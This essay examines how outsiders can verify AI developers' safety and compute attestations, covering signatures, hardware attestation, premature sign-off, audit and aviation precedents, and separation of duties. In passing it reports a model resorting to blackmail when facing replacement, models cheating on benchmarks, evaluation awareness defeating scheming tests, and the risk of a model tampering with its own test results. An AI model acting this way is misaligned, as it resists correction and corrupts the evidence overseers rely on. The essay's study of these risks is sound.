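# Independent verification of AI developers' safety and compute-use attestations

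## What AI developers attest to, and who relies on it

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about which safety tests they ran on a model and what the results were, whether they followed their own safety rules, what they trained the model on, and how much computing power they used. Regulators, customers, insurers and the public make decisions based on these statements, but few people outside the company see the evidence behind them. Independent verification means that someone the company does not control checks the statements against that evidence. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors have done comparable work for decades, but the practice is new in AI, and much of it has only been proposed.

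Meta made one such attestation in July 2024, when it released the Llama 3.1 family of language models. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, states that the largest model has 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights). It also states that Meta trained this model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). This total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute.

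The numbers at least fit together. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, and

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

Anyone can also confirm the parameter count, because Meta released the weights. But Meta did not release the training data, so readers have to take its word for the token count, and therefore for the computing total calculated from it. Even an exact total for this run would not show how much computing went into the experiments that preceded it. This is no reason to think that Meta's figures are wrong, but invented figures could have passed the same arithmetic check.

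### Attestation, evaluation, verification, audit

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person or organisation that something specific is true. A report that a company publishes under its own name counts as signed. The relying party is whoever acts on the attestation without having seen the evidence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord was a promise rather than an attestation, because its contents could not yet be judged true or false. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. If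 a committee reports that its company complied, that report will be a claim that can be checked.

Verification is easily confused with evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property, such as a training compute figure, is true. It uses "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The narrower everyday sense of evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, is enough for most purposes. For example, measuring how often Llama 3.1 answers chemistry questions correctly is evaluation, while checking whether Meta really got the score it published is verification.

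In an audit, an outside verifier (a person or body independent of the developer) conducts a structured examination, then states a conclusion and a level of confidence in it. Brundage and colleagues grade that confidence using four AI Assurance Levels.

An outside verifier might confirm that a developer ran a test and reported it honestly, but the relying party would still have to judge how much the result shows about safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate as the scope of testing widens from a single model to several interacting ones.

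The word "attestation" has two other uses. In accountancy, it means an auditor's examination of a statement that somebody else has made, and the opinion the auditor issues on it. In computer security, a hardware attestation is a message, signed with a key held inside a processor, that reports the chip's identity and the software it is running. Below, "attestation" without a qualifier means the developer's own statement.

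### What developers state, and who acts on it

Developers report evaluation results mostly in system cards, the documents they publish alongside a new model. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, a typical example, Anthropic reported that the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one variant of an invented scenario in which a newer system was going to replace it.

In the same release, Anthropic made a statement about its compliance with its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it had put the stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections in place as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Checking this statement takes different evidence from checking a test score, because a verifier must establish whether the protections exist and whether the company followed its own procedure in deciding on them.

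Anthropic stated that it had trained on public internet text up to March 2025, licensed or commissioned data, data from users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself. Outsiders can check very little of a description this general. Training compute figures, such as those in Meta's paper, are more exact, so errors in them are easier to prove.

Governments have begun to base policy on such statements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. According to the report, many governments are likely to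 want confidence that a model has undergone proper safety testing before they allow it to be deployed.

Commercial reliance is probably broader. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model seldom has the staff to test it, and a software firm that builds on the model passes the model's properties on to its own customers. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a software firm would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. They count investors and insurers among those who need reliable ways to check a developer's claims. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms from their cover altogether rather than rely on anyone's assurances.

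### What a signature shows

Cryptography gives a precise answer to part of the problem, and it is worth being clear about which part.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file using a public method. The same file always yields the same fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the fingerprint is 256 bits long whether the file holds one sentence or all the weights of a large model. Changing a single character, for example turning the 3.8 in Meta's figure into 3.7, produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as the original.

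A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a signer. The developer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. To sign a document *m*, it computes the hash *H(m)* and combines it with the private key to produce a signature *s*. A reader recomputes *H(m)* from the document in hand and uses the public key to test whether *s* matches. If it does, then whoever held the private key signed exactly this text, and nobody has altered it since. (The reader must also have grounds to think that the public key really is the developer's and that no thief has got hold of the private one.)

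A developer can sign a false statement as easily as a true one, and the signature will be valid either way. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a machine-readable label for the risks of AI systems, distinguishes integrity from truthfulness. A signed hash guarantees that the reported values are the ones the developer signed, but not that the developer ran the evaluation on a representative, unmanipulated set of questions. The paper warns that a developer could pick flattering metrics or a convenient test set and then sign the result.

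The proposed remedy is for independent auditors to re-run the evaluation on the same data, using the hash to confirm that the data is unchanged. This would expose a false score. It would do less about a test set that gives misleadingly good results, since the auditor would reproduce them. Someone would also have to judge whether the questions are a fair test.

Hardware attestation narrows the gap from another side, because the developer no longer writes the message. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for public agencies that use a model to score grant applications. When the sealed area of the processor starts up, the chip hashes the program code, the model's weights, the scoring rubric and prompt template, and the security settings, and chains these hashes into a single measurement $\mathcal{M}$. It then produces the report

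$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{CPU}(\mathcal{M} \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{timestamp}),$$

where the double bars mean that the items stand end to end. The nonce is a number used only once, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. A verifier independent of the agency compares the report with a public list of approved hashes, which the agency signed and logged when it adopted the policy and so cannot quietly rewrite.

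*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes plain terms for the possible outcomes of verification. The machine's state is "attested" if its measurements match the reference values, "contested" if they arrive but don't match, for instance because the operator loaded a different model, and "expired" if the evidence or a key behind it is out of date. A contested result is more informative than a missing report because it documents a discrepancy. An attested result covers only what the machine loaded, so a badly designed test would still produce one if it ran on approved software with the approved weights.

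### From "the developer signed" to "the claim is true"

A relying party who has an authentic signature and wants to believe the claim must therefore assume a good deal more. Written out for a safety test, the assumptions are these:

1. The developer had finished the checks before anyone signed. Brundage and colleagues report internal pressure on safety teams to sign off early so that a release can keep its date.
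2. The people who tested and the people who signed did not depend on the answer. A developer decides whether its own model is too risky to release while it competes on speed and market position.
3. An outsider could see the evidence. Developers that grant access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence what the outsider examines and publishes.
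4. The model they tested is the model the statement names. Companies adjust models and the surrounding software all the time, and a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.
5. The test ran as the developer reported it, with the same questions, settings and tools.
6. The figures are right.
7. The developer left nothing out, such as an unfavourable result or a second training run.
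8. A false statement would cost the signer something.

A reader needs all eight assumptions to have good reason to believe a claim because a developer signed it. The claim can still be true if some of them fail, as when a developer signs too early, without any outsider involved, and turns out to be right. The assumptions that the figures are right and that nothing is missing concern the content of the statement. Nuclear inspectors call these properties the correctness and completeness of a declaration. The other assumptions concern how the statement came about, and they matter because the reader usually cannot inspect the content directly.

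Completeness is easier to overlook than accuracy, since every figure reported may be accurate. For example, the label that Wasi and colleagues propose requires a developer to report the energy used in the final training run of the released model, but makes reporting on experimental runs and abandoned versions optional. A developer could fill in the compulsory field correctly and omit the rest. Meta's figure for its largest Llama model is incomplete in the same way.

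Small doubts about the eight assumptions also add up. Someone who was 95% sure of each, and whose doubts were unrelated, would be only about 66% sure of all eight together (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Real doubts are related, because a company prepared to misstate a figure is probably prepared to omit one, so the calculation is only an illustration. Still, it suggests why strengthening one assumption, for example with an excellent signature scheme, may do little to raise confidence in all eight.

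Unlike the other factors, the consequences of making a false statement provide no evidence about any particular test, but they affect whether there is reason to expect the others to hold. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which responsible developers pay for safety work while less careful ones make similar claims more cheaply. If developers face no consequences for lying or carelessness, a careful developer's attestation is indistinguishable from anyone else's.

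### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

Much of this agenda goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Technology companies were then publishing many ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether a company acted on them. The report argued that people trust aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind airline safety, not because manufacturers advertise their concern for it. It said developers should make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely, even if they can't settle them with certainty.

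The 2020 report "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended ten mechanisms, including institutional ones such as third-party auditing and incident sharing, software ones such as audit trails, and hardware ones such as security features for AI chips. It also recommended that at least one laboratory estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail and report on whether others could adopt the method. The report counted rival developers among those who rely on such claims, since a company that cannot tell whether its competitors are cutting corners has a reason to do the same. It expected verifiable claims to reduce that pressure and make oversight more effective. It acknowledged that verification alone would not ensure responsible development, because some important claims cannot be verified and governments and standards organisations would still have to align developers'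 incentives with the public interest. OpenAI, where two of the five lead authors worked, wrote at the time that it would be looking to adopt several of the mechanisms.

Since then three American states have adopted disclosure frameworks, researchers have designed ways for chips to report which model they are running, and six companies have promised to hire external auditors.

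## Attestations signed before the checks are complete

A reader learns something from a developer's signature only if the developer would probably not have signed a false claim. A developer who signs a safety statement halfway through testing doesn't yet know whether the model will fail, so they are almost as likely to sign for a model that will fail as for one that will pass.

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how much evidence a signature provides:

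$$\frac{P(\text{signed} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{signed} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The reader multiplies their initial odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the signature doesn't change the odds.

Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any statement, that a model has an 80% chance of meeting its safety standard, which is odds of 4 to 1. The developer completes all its checks, then signs 95% of the time if the model meets the standard and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A signature is therefore 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if the model meets the standard. Seeing one raises the odds to 76 to 1, so the reader can be about 99% confident that the model meets the standard.

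If the release date is fixed and the developer signs more or less regardless, a failing model might get the signature 90% of the time. The ratio then drops to about 1.06, and the reader's confidence rises only to about 81%, even though the statement could be word for word the same as the earlier one.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Imagine ten checks, exactly one of which would expose the fault if there is one, with each equally likely to be the one that matters. The developer signs after six. There is a 60% chance that the crucial check is among the six, in which case a failing model still gets the signature 5% of the time. There is a 40% chance that it is among the four still open, in which case nothing stops the developer from signing:

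$$0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.43$$

The ratio is then about 2.2 and the reader's confidence about 90%. (One could argue that the last term should be 0.95, since this developer sometimes withholds its signature even when it has found no fault. That gives 41% instead of 43%, and still about 90% at the end.)

| When the developer signs | Chance of signing if the model fails | Likelihood ratio | Reader's confidence afterwards |
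|---|---|---|---|
| After all ten checks | 5% | 19 | 98.7% |
| After nine | 14.5% | 6.6 | 96.3% |
| After six | 43% | 2.2 | 89.8% |
| Regardless of the checks | 90% | 1.06 | 80.9% |

After nine passes, passing the tenth check cuts the remaining doubt by almost two-thirds, from 3.7% to 1.3%. The example assumes that all the checks are equally likely to find the fault, but those still open on release day tend to be the slow and difficult ones, which may be the most informative. If there were a 70% chance that the check that would find the fault was among the last four, the reader's confidence after six passes would be only about 84%.

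A careful developer also suffers if readers can't tell when it signed. A reader who thought it equally likely that the developer had completed its checks and that it had signed regardless would be about 89% confident, even if the developer had completed every check.

All these probabilities are invented. Estimating them for a real developer would require a record of models that later turned out to fail their standard, and of whether the developer had signed attestations for them, but nobody has such a record for AI.

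### Promises, partial results and false dates

A premature attestation is one signed before the checks it describes are complete. Many statements about unfinished work are not premature attestations, because they don't claim that the work is finished.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 provides several examples. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic promised to publish a Sabotage Risk Report "shortly after the launch". It published the report, which assesses the risk that the model would covertly undermine people's work, on 10 February, five days after the launch. On launch day, the promise was evidence that Anthropic intended to publish the report, but it gave readers no information about what the report would conclude.

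The same document contains partial results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had three working days with an early version of the model. It found no cases of the model sabotaging safety research on its set of tasks, but said it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had not looked at other routes to harm. This is a good attestation of a small claim, but shortening it to "the institute found the model safe" would be misleading.

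A statement of completed checks goes further, because the signer says that a defined set of tests has finished and gives the outcome. This kind of statement can be premature, because a developer can sign it before the tests finish. Readers can reasonably assume that an unfavourable result would have changed what the developer signed.

A false date misleads readers even if the reported test result is correct. Suppose a developer releases a model on Monday, finishes a test on Thursday and enters Monday's date on the record. Readers will believe that the test could have stopped the release, when the developer finished it three days too late.

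Ordinary phrasing is often ambiguous. "We test our models thoroughly before release" could be a description of a policy, a promise about the next model or a claim about the current one. A statement that names the test, the model and the date the test finished is much clearer.

### How auditors, banks and drug makers have dealt with early signing

Financial auditors have studied their own version of this problem for decades. An audit consists of many small steps, and a team member signs off each one on a document called a work paper. Researchers call it "premature sign-off" when an auditor signs off a required step without doing the work or noting that it was left undone. In a survey for the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, which the American accounting profession set up in the 1970s, more than half of the auditors who replied admitted to doing this. When Paul Coram and colleagues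 surveyed Australian auditors in 2003, 63% said they at least sometimes did something that lowered the quality of an audit, a broader category that also includes skimming documents and accepting weak explanations from clients.

These surveys show that the practice was common among trained people whose job is to check things. They don't provide the probabilities needed for the likelihood ratio, because an auditor who skipped one step in ten years and an auditor who skipped one every week would both answer yes to "have you ever". People may also be reluctant to admit misconduct, even anonymously.

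The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit that the US Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies. In a set of orders in December 2022, the PCAOB (2022) found that staff of KPMG India had signed off dozens of blank work papers during a 2017 audit. The staff later replaced the blanks with completed papers, in many cases after the firm had issued its audit report. The firm knew that its software let people change a document without changing the sign-off date, so the original dates remained. The PCAOB fined the firm $1 million, fined the partner in charge $75,000 and suspended him for a year.

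In the same set of orders, the PCAOB fined KPMG Colombia $4 million for several violations. The firm admitted that its staff had altered documents from two audits before a 2016 inspection and given them to the inspectors. Staff had used administrators' passwords to backdate changes. The PCAOB found that two auditors at KPMG Korea discovered that their team had relied on the previous year's work papers for part of an audit. They then wrote additional papers to mislead inspectors about what the team had done at the time.

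The PCAOB (2023) found that a partner at the Indian firm K G Somani had not performed all the necessary procedures before the firm released its report on a 2020 audit. In August 2023 it fined the firm and the partner $175,000 in total, although the case involved no forged dates. The regulator did not need to show that the client's accounts were wrong, because releasing an audit report before completing the procedures is itself a violation.

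In the American foreclosure cases that came to light in 2010, employees signed sworn statements in bulk without first checking the facts. In many states, a bank that wanted to seize a home could give the court an affidavit in which an employee swore from personal knowledge that the borrower owed the money. Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a document-signing team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without personal knowledge of the facts. If he worked 21 eight-hour days a month, he had about one minute for each. Journalists called the practice "robo-signing". In 2012, five large mortgage companies reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

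Many of those borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, so an affidavit could be right about the debt even when the signer falsely claimed to have checked the facts. But someone who signs 10,000 documents a month without checking them will sign the mistaken ones too, so a judge learned little from reading one of these affidavits. A safety officer with a hundred test summaries to approve on the eve of a launch would be in a similar position to the signer.

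US drug manufacturing rules address the problem earlier, when people make the record. They require manufacturers to follow written production procedures and document each one "at the time of performance". The record of each batch must show when each significant step took place, who did it and who supervised or checked it. In guidance on these rules, the Food and Drug Administration says that laboratory staff may not write results on scraps of paper and throw them away after copying the results into the official notebook.

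Someone who fills in a record afterwards knows how the batch turned out and can make the record fit. They may do this innocently, by replacing details they have forgotten with what usually happens. People who record results during the work do so before anyone knows whether those results will be convenient. If they miss an entry, the line stays blank unless someone falsifies it.

This ought to be easier in AI testing than in a drug factory, because software runs most of the tests and can automatically log each run's start, settings and result. But the developer usually administers the computers that hold the logs, which is the same weakness as at KPMG Colombia.

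A more recent dispute concerns Delve, a startup that sells AI software for obtaining security certifications. In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name "DeepDelver" accused it of faking compliance. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on how well a company protects data. One version of this report covers an observation period of months. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that controls were marked as effective when evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response testing was missing.

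Delve denies this. According to IANS Research, the company says it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's article for the business magazine *Inc.*, reports that Delve attributed similarities between reports to standard templates. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* quotes chief executive Karun Kaushik blaming a "targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor" who had stolen and misrepresented company data. He also said that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", apologised to customers and offered them free repeat audits. The startup accelerator Y Combinator has parted ways with the company.

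The allegations remain unproven. If the timing allegation is true, however, the problem would be clear without inspecting any customer's security, because an auditor who writes in March that controls worked until June can't have accounted for anything that went wrong in April.

### Release dates and safety documents in AI

AI developers have repeatedly released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety testing. OpenAI launched its research assistant, deep research, on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said it regarded the first release as experimental and had already tested the model for safety.

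Google may well have finished the relevant tests before 25 March and needed the extra weeks to write them up, so the card's lateness doesn't necessarily mean the attestation was premature. But for those three weeks, people using the model had only a general assurance, and when the card appeared, they couldn't easily tell which results Google already had at release.

Testing periods also appear to have become shorter. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If so, a test lasting a few days would have missed them. OpenAI said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and better automation does let testers do more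 in a day than they could in 2023. The length of a testing period is therefore a rough guide to what testers could have found, and should be considered alongside the list of tests they ran.

Outside testers rarely choose the schedule. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have substantial influence over the timing of any assessment that uses non-public information. If a developer grants access a week before launch, testers can't complete a month-long test in time.

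Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing that same model, to analyse results and to fix problems "under time pressure". A model with dangerous hidden goals could use this access to tamper with its own test results. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Claude Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of such goals. It also warned that teams with compressed timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

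### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether models covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend, which it calls scheming. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint, or saved copy, of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model ten days later, on 5 February.

Apollo's explanation appears in Anthropic's system card, in a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to provide a formal assessment "at this stage". According to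 the summary, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A well-behaved model will pass a test for sabotage, but a badly behaved one that recognises the test may pass too. A pass is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Lack of time was only part of Apollo's problem. Its existing tests had stopped being informative, and solving that scientific problem would have taken longer than Apollo was willing to take before the release. Evaluation awareness does not always prevent Apollo from reporting. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 of its assessments, and the entry for Claude Opus 4.6 is the only one in which Apollo declined to give an assessment. In May 2026, Apollo reported findings on Meta's Muse Spark, even though that model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen.

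The UK AI Security Institute encountered a version of the same problem but published its findings, with a warning that the model might behave differently outside a test. Apollo published no findings that anyone could quote as a pass. In the institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when the institute asked it directly which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time. Apollo's "high levels" came from different tests and don't necessarily contradict the 2.3%.

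Both responses seem defensible, but Apollo's probably adds more value to its other assessments, because readers have reason to pay attention to a signature from an assessor that sometimes declines to sign.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic buried the missing assessment as a procedural footnote and treated it as a non-event. The first complaint seems unfair, since Anthropic gave the matter its own section, began by saying that the work had not produced conclusive results and printed a summary that Apollo had endorsed. Anthropic did not present an incomplete check as complete, so this was not a premature attestation. The second complaint is stronger. The release went ahead without an assessment from Apollo, a leading outside tester, which suggests that Anthropic had not made one a condition of release.

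### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a release gate. The developer lists the checks that matter and blocks the model's release until all of them are complete. US drug makers already work this way because the law requires laboratory confirmation that each batch meets its final specifications before release. Premature signing raises the chance that a failing model gets a signature, and a working gate would lower that chance.

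A gate depends on its list of checks and on the rule for marking each one complete. The staff at KPMG India had a list, but they marked items complete by signing blank pages. Each check must also be able to fail. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 4.6's benchmark scores had roughly reached the point where the company could no longer easily use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software built around it. They may have been right, but nobody knows how often such a survey would clear a model that had crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself wrote that confidently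 ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult.

Trusted timestamps deal with false dates. The developer computes a hash of a test record *m* and sends it to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time *t* and signs the pair:

$$\tau = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{service}}(H(m) \,\|\, t)$$

Anyone who later receives the record can recompute the hash and confirm that this exact file existed at time *t*. The developer does not have to reveal the file's contents to the service. Such a timestamp would have exposed the substitution at KPMG India, because a completed work paper has a different hash from a blank one. It would also have made backdating much harder at KPMG Colombia, because the administrators' passwords would not have given access to an outside service's key.

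However, a timestamp shows only that the file existed by *t*. The file may be much older, and it may be false or even blank. Developers could also timestamp several versions of a result and later show only the one they like, unless the service keeps a public, numbered log of everything a developer submits.

Fixing the test plan in advance makes that kind of selection easier to spot. Before testing begins, the developer writes down and timestamps which tests it will run, on which version of the model, and what result would count as a failure. Readers can then compare the final statement with the plan and see which tests are missing.

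Some evidence from medicine suggests that committing to a measure in advance changes what people report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published after 2000, when researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

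A rigid plan can also make a tester publish results it doesn't trust. If Apollo had been required to run its planned tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and publish the scores, it would have produced numbers it did not believe in. Plans therefore need to allow amendments, each with a date and a reason, so that readers can see whether the tester changed the plan before or after seeing the results.

The easiest remedy is to list the unfinished checks in the attestation itself. This requires no new technology and makes an otherwise premature claim accurate when it is signed. The main risk is that the list becomes boilerplate, such as "testing is ongoing", which is true of almost every model. A specific disclosure, such as "we have not completed the test for assistance with nerve agents", may well change somebody's decision. A developer can also leave an awkward item off the list, which is one reason to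 publish the plan first.

Finally, a signer can accept a duty to correct the attestation. American audit standards already require auditors who learn of facts that existed when they issued a report, and that might have changed it, to investigate and, where necessary, take steps to stop people relying on the report. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger rule for AI audits. Findings would state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true, for instance because the developer has changed the model.

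Anthropic's system card gives an example of voluntary correction. The company logged four rounds of changes between 6 February and 6 March 2026. In one, it lowered a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection method found three more cases of cheating by the model. In another, it re-examined 11 suspicious answers on BrowseComp, a web-search test, reran those problems without the leaked solutions and found that 8 of the answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These changes are tiny, but the log gives the old and new scores and the reason for each change, so readers can judge how much they matter.

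However, corrections reach people after they have acted on the attestation. They also require someone to keep checking after it is signed, so a developer that signs early and then moves its testers to the next model will not find the errors it needs to correct.

### Qualified statements and the cost of waiting

Developers can object that they would never release anything if they waited for every check. Some tests take months, testers keep inventing new ones, and some problems appear only when many people use a model. Meanwhile, rivals would release their own models. A delay would also keep the model from people who would benefit from it, including those who would use it to find security flaws or do medical research.

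The objection is sound in some cases, and the earlier example helps to show which. If the developer signs and releases the model after six of the ten checks, the chance of a faulty release is 0.2 × 0.43, or 8.6%. If it finishes all ten, the chance is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. Finishing the last four checks therefore prevents a faulty release in 7.6% of cases. On these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 7.6% of the harm from a faulty release. Waiting probably isn't worthwhile for a model that might give poor restaurant recommendations, but a delay of several weeks seems worthwhile for one that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

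But this is an argument about when to release. It doesn't justify signing a statement that the checks are complete when they aren't. A developer that decides to release early can still describe its position accurately, by signing a qualified statement. For example:

> As of 5 March, we have completed six of the ten checks in our published plan, and the model passed all six. The four checks listed below are not yet complete, and we make no claim about the risks they cover. We will publish their results by 2 April. If the model fails any of them, we will withdraw access until we have fixed the problem.

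Auditors have long used this approach. An auditor who is satisfied with most of a company's accounts but could not examine one part can issue a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. An auditor who could not gather enough evidence to judge the accounts as a whole issues a disclaimer, meaning no opinion. The UK AI Security Institute's findings on Claude Opus 4.6 resemble a qualified opinion, and Apollo's decision resembles a disclaimer.

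Qualified statements also let relying parties make different decisions from the same evidence. In the example, a reader who knows that six of ten checks are done can be about 90% confident. This may be enough for a company that wants help drafting marketing emails, while a hospital that needs to be 98% confident can wait until April. If the developer had signed an unqualified statement early, the hospital might have believed that it could already be 98% confident.

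US rules allow manufacturers to release some radioactive medicines for medical scans before sterility testing is complete, because the medicines decay within hours, sooner than the test can finish. Manufacturers must still complete the test as soon as possible. The exception covers only named tests on a named class of product, and anyone can verify the reason for it. A developer that wants to release a model before all checks are complete could follow this precedent by explaining why each unfinished check can't be completed in time and what the developer will do in the meantime.

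The comparison doesn't hold when a release is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it if an unfinished check later finds a problem, although it can't undo harm that has already happened. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, as they could with Meta's Llama 3.1, the company can't recall the copies or keep a promise to withdraw access. The argument for completing the checks first is therefore much stronger for these releases.

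Qualification could also become a habit, because a developer that faces no penalty for listing an item as open may leave it open forever. A deadline helps, especially if the statement expires when the deadline passes without a result. If the results for the specimen above were still unpublished on 3 April, anyone relying on it would know that the developer had broken its word.

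## Separation of duties between those who build, test, sign and pay

A developer can complete every check before signing an attestation and still mislead readers if the people who ran the checks wanted a particular result. The usual precaution is separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody both does the work and approves it.

Separation of duties comes from accounting, where textbooks usually divide a payment into four duties. One person authorises it, another holds the money, a third records it in the accounts, and a fourth reconciles the accounts with the bank statement. An employee with all four duties could invent a supplier, pay it, record the payment as office rent and then confirm that everything matched. If four people share the work, a thief needs accomplices. People also catch more honest mistakes this way, because they notice others' errors more readily than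 their own.

Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after its Singapore trader Nick Leeson lost more than £800 million. Leeson ran both the trading desk and the office that settled and recorded its trades, so he could hide his losses in an account he controlled.

Aviation has a stricter version for dangerous work. US airlines must list the maintenance jobs that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and an inspector must check each one. Federal rules forbid inspectors from checking work they did themselves. The inspectors belong to a separate unit, and only their own supervisors can overrule them, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, who could still put the schedule first.

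A rule requiring separate inspection protects only the jobs it lists. In September 1991 a Continental Express plane broke up over Texas, killing all 14 people on board, because 47 screws were missing from the front edge of its tailplane. An inspector had helped the mechanics remove screws the night before, and the next shift didn't realise that nobody had put them back. The airline had not listed the job as one that needed a separate inspection.

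### Dividing the work at an AI developer

A safety attestation involves at least six duties: training the model, designing the tests, running them, interpreting the results, deciding whether to release the model, and signing the statement. These correspond only loosely to the duties separated in accounting. The training team has custody of the model, the release decision is a kind of authorisation, the test log is the record, and re-running a test to check the score is reconciliation.

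Some combinations are more dangerous than others.

| The same people... | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| train the model and design its tests | They test only for faults they have already thought of, or train the model on material that resembles the test |
| run the tests and interpret the results | They put an unwelcome result down to a technical fault and run the test again |
| interpret the results and decide on release | They read a borderline result in the way that keeps the launch date |
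| decide on release and certify the results | They vouch for the evidence behind their own decision |

Having the same team train a model and design its tests is risky even when everyone is honest. Suppose a team trained a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, and assumed that people would ask directly. The team would probably test it with direct requests too, and might never discover that the model helps anyone who claims to be writing a novel.

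Re-running a test can produce a misleading pass even if nobody fabricates a result. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test 30% of the time. If the team blames each failure on the setup and allows itself three attempts, the model will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Repeats should still be allowed, because some failures really are setup faults, but someone other than the people who ran the test should decide which runs to discard, preferably before seeing the scores.

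There is a good argument for having the chief executive alone sign for the release decision, because they then can't later blame the safety team. But the people who ran the tests should sign separately for the results.

Developers' published arrangements separate some of these duties. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's policy at that time gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, was appointed to that post in October 2024. His knowledge of the models qualified him for it, but his appointment also meant that a leader of the company's research helped judge whether the results of that research were safe to release.

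### Two keys and two people

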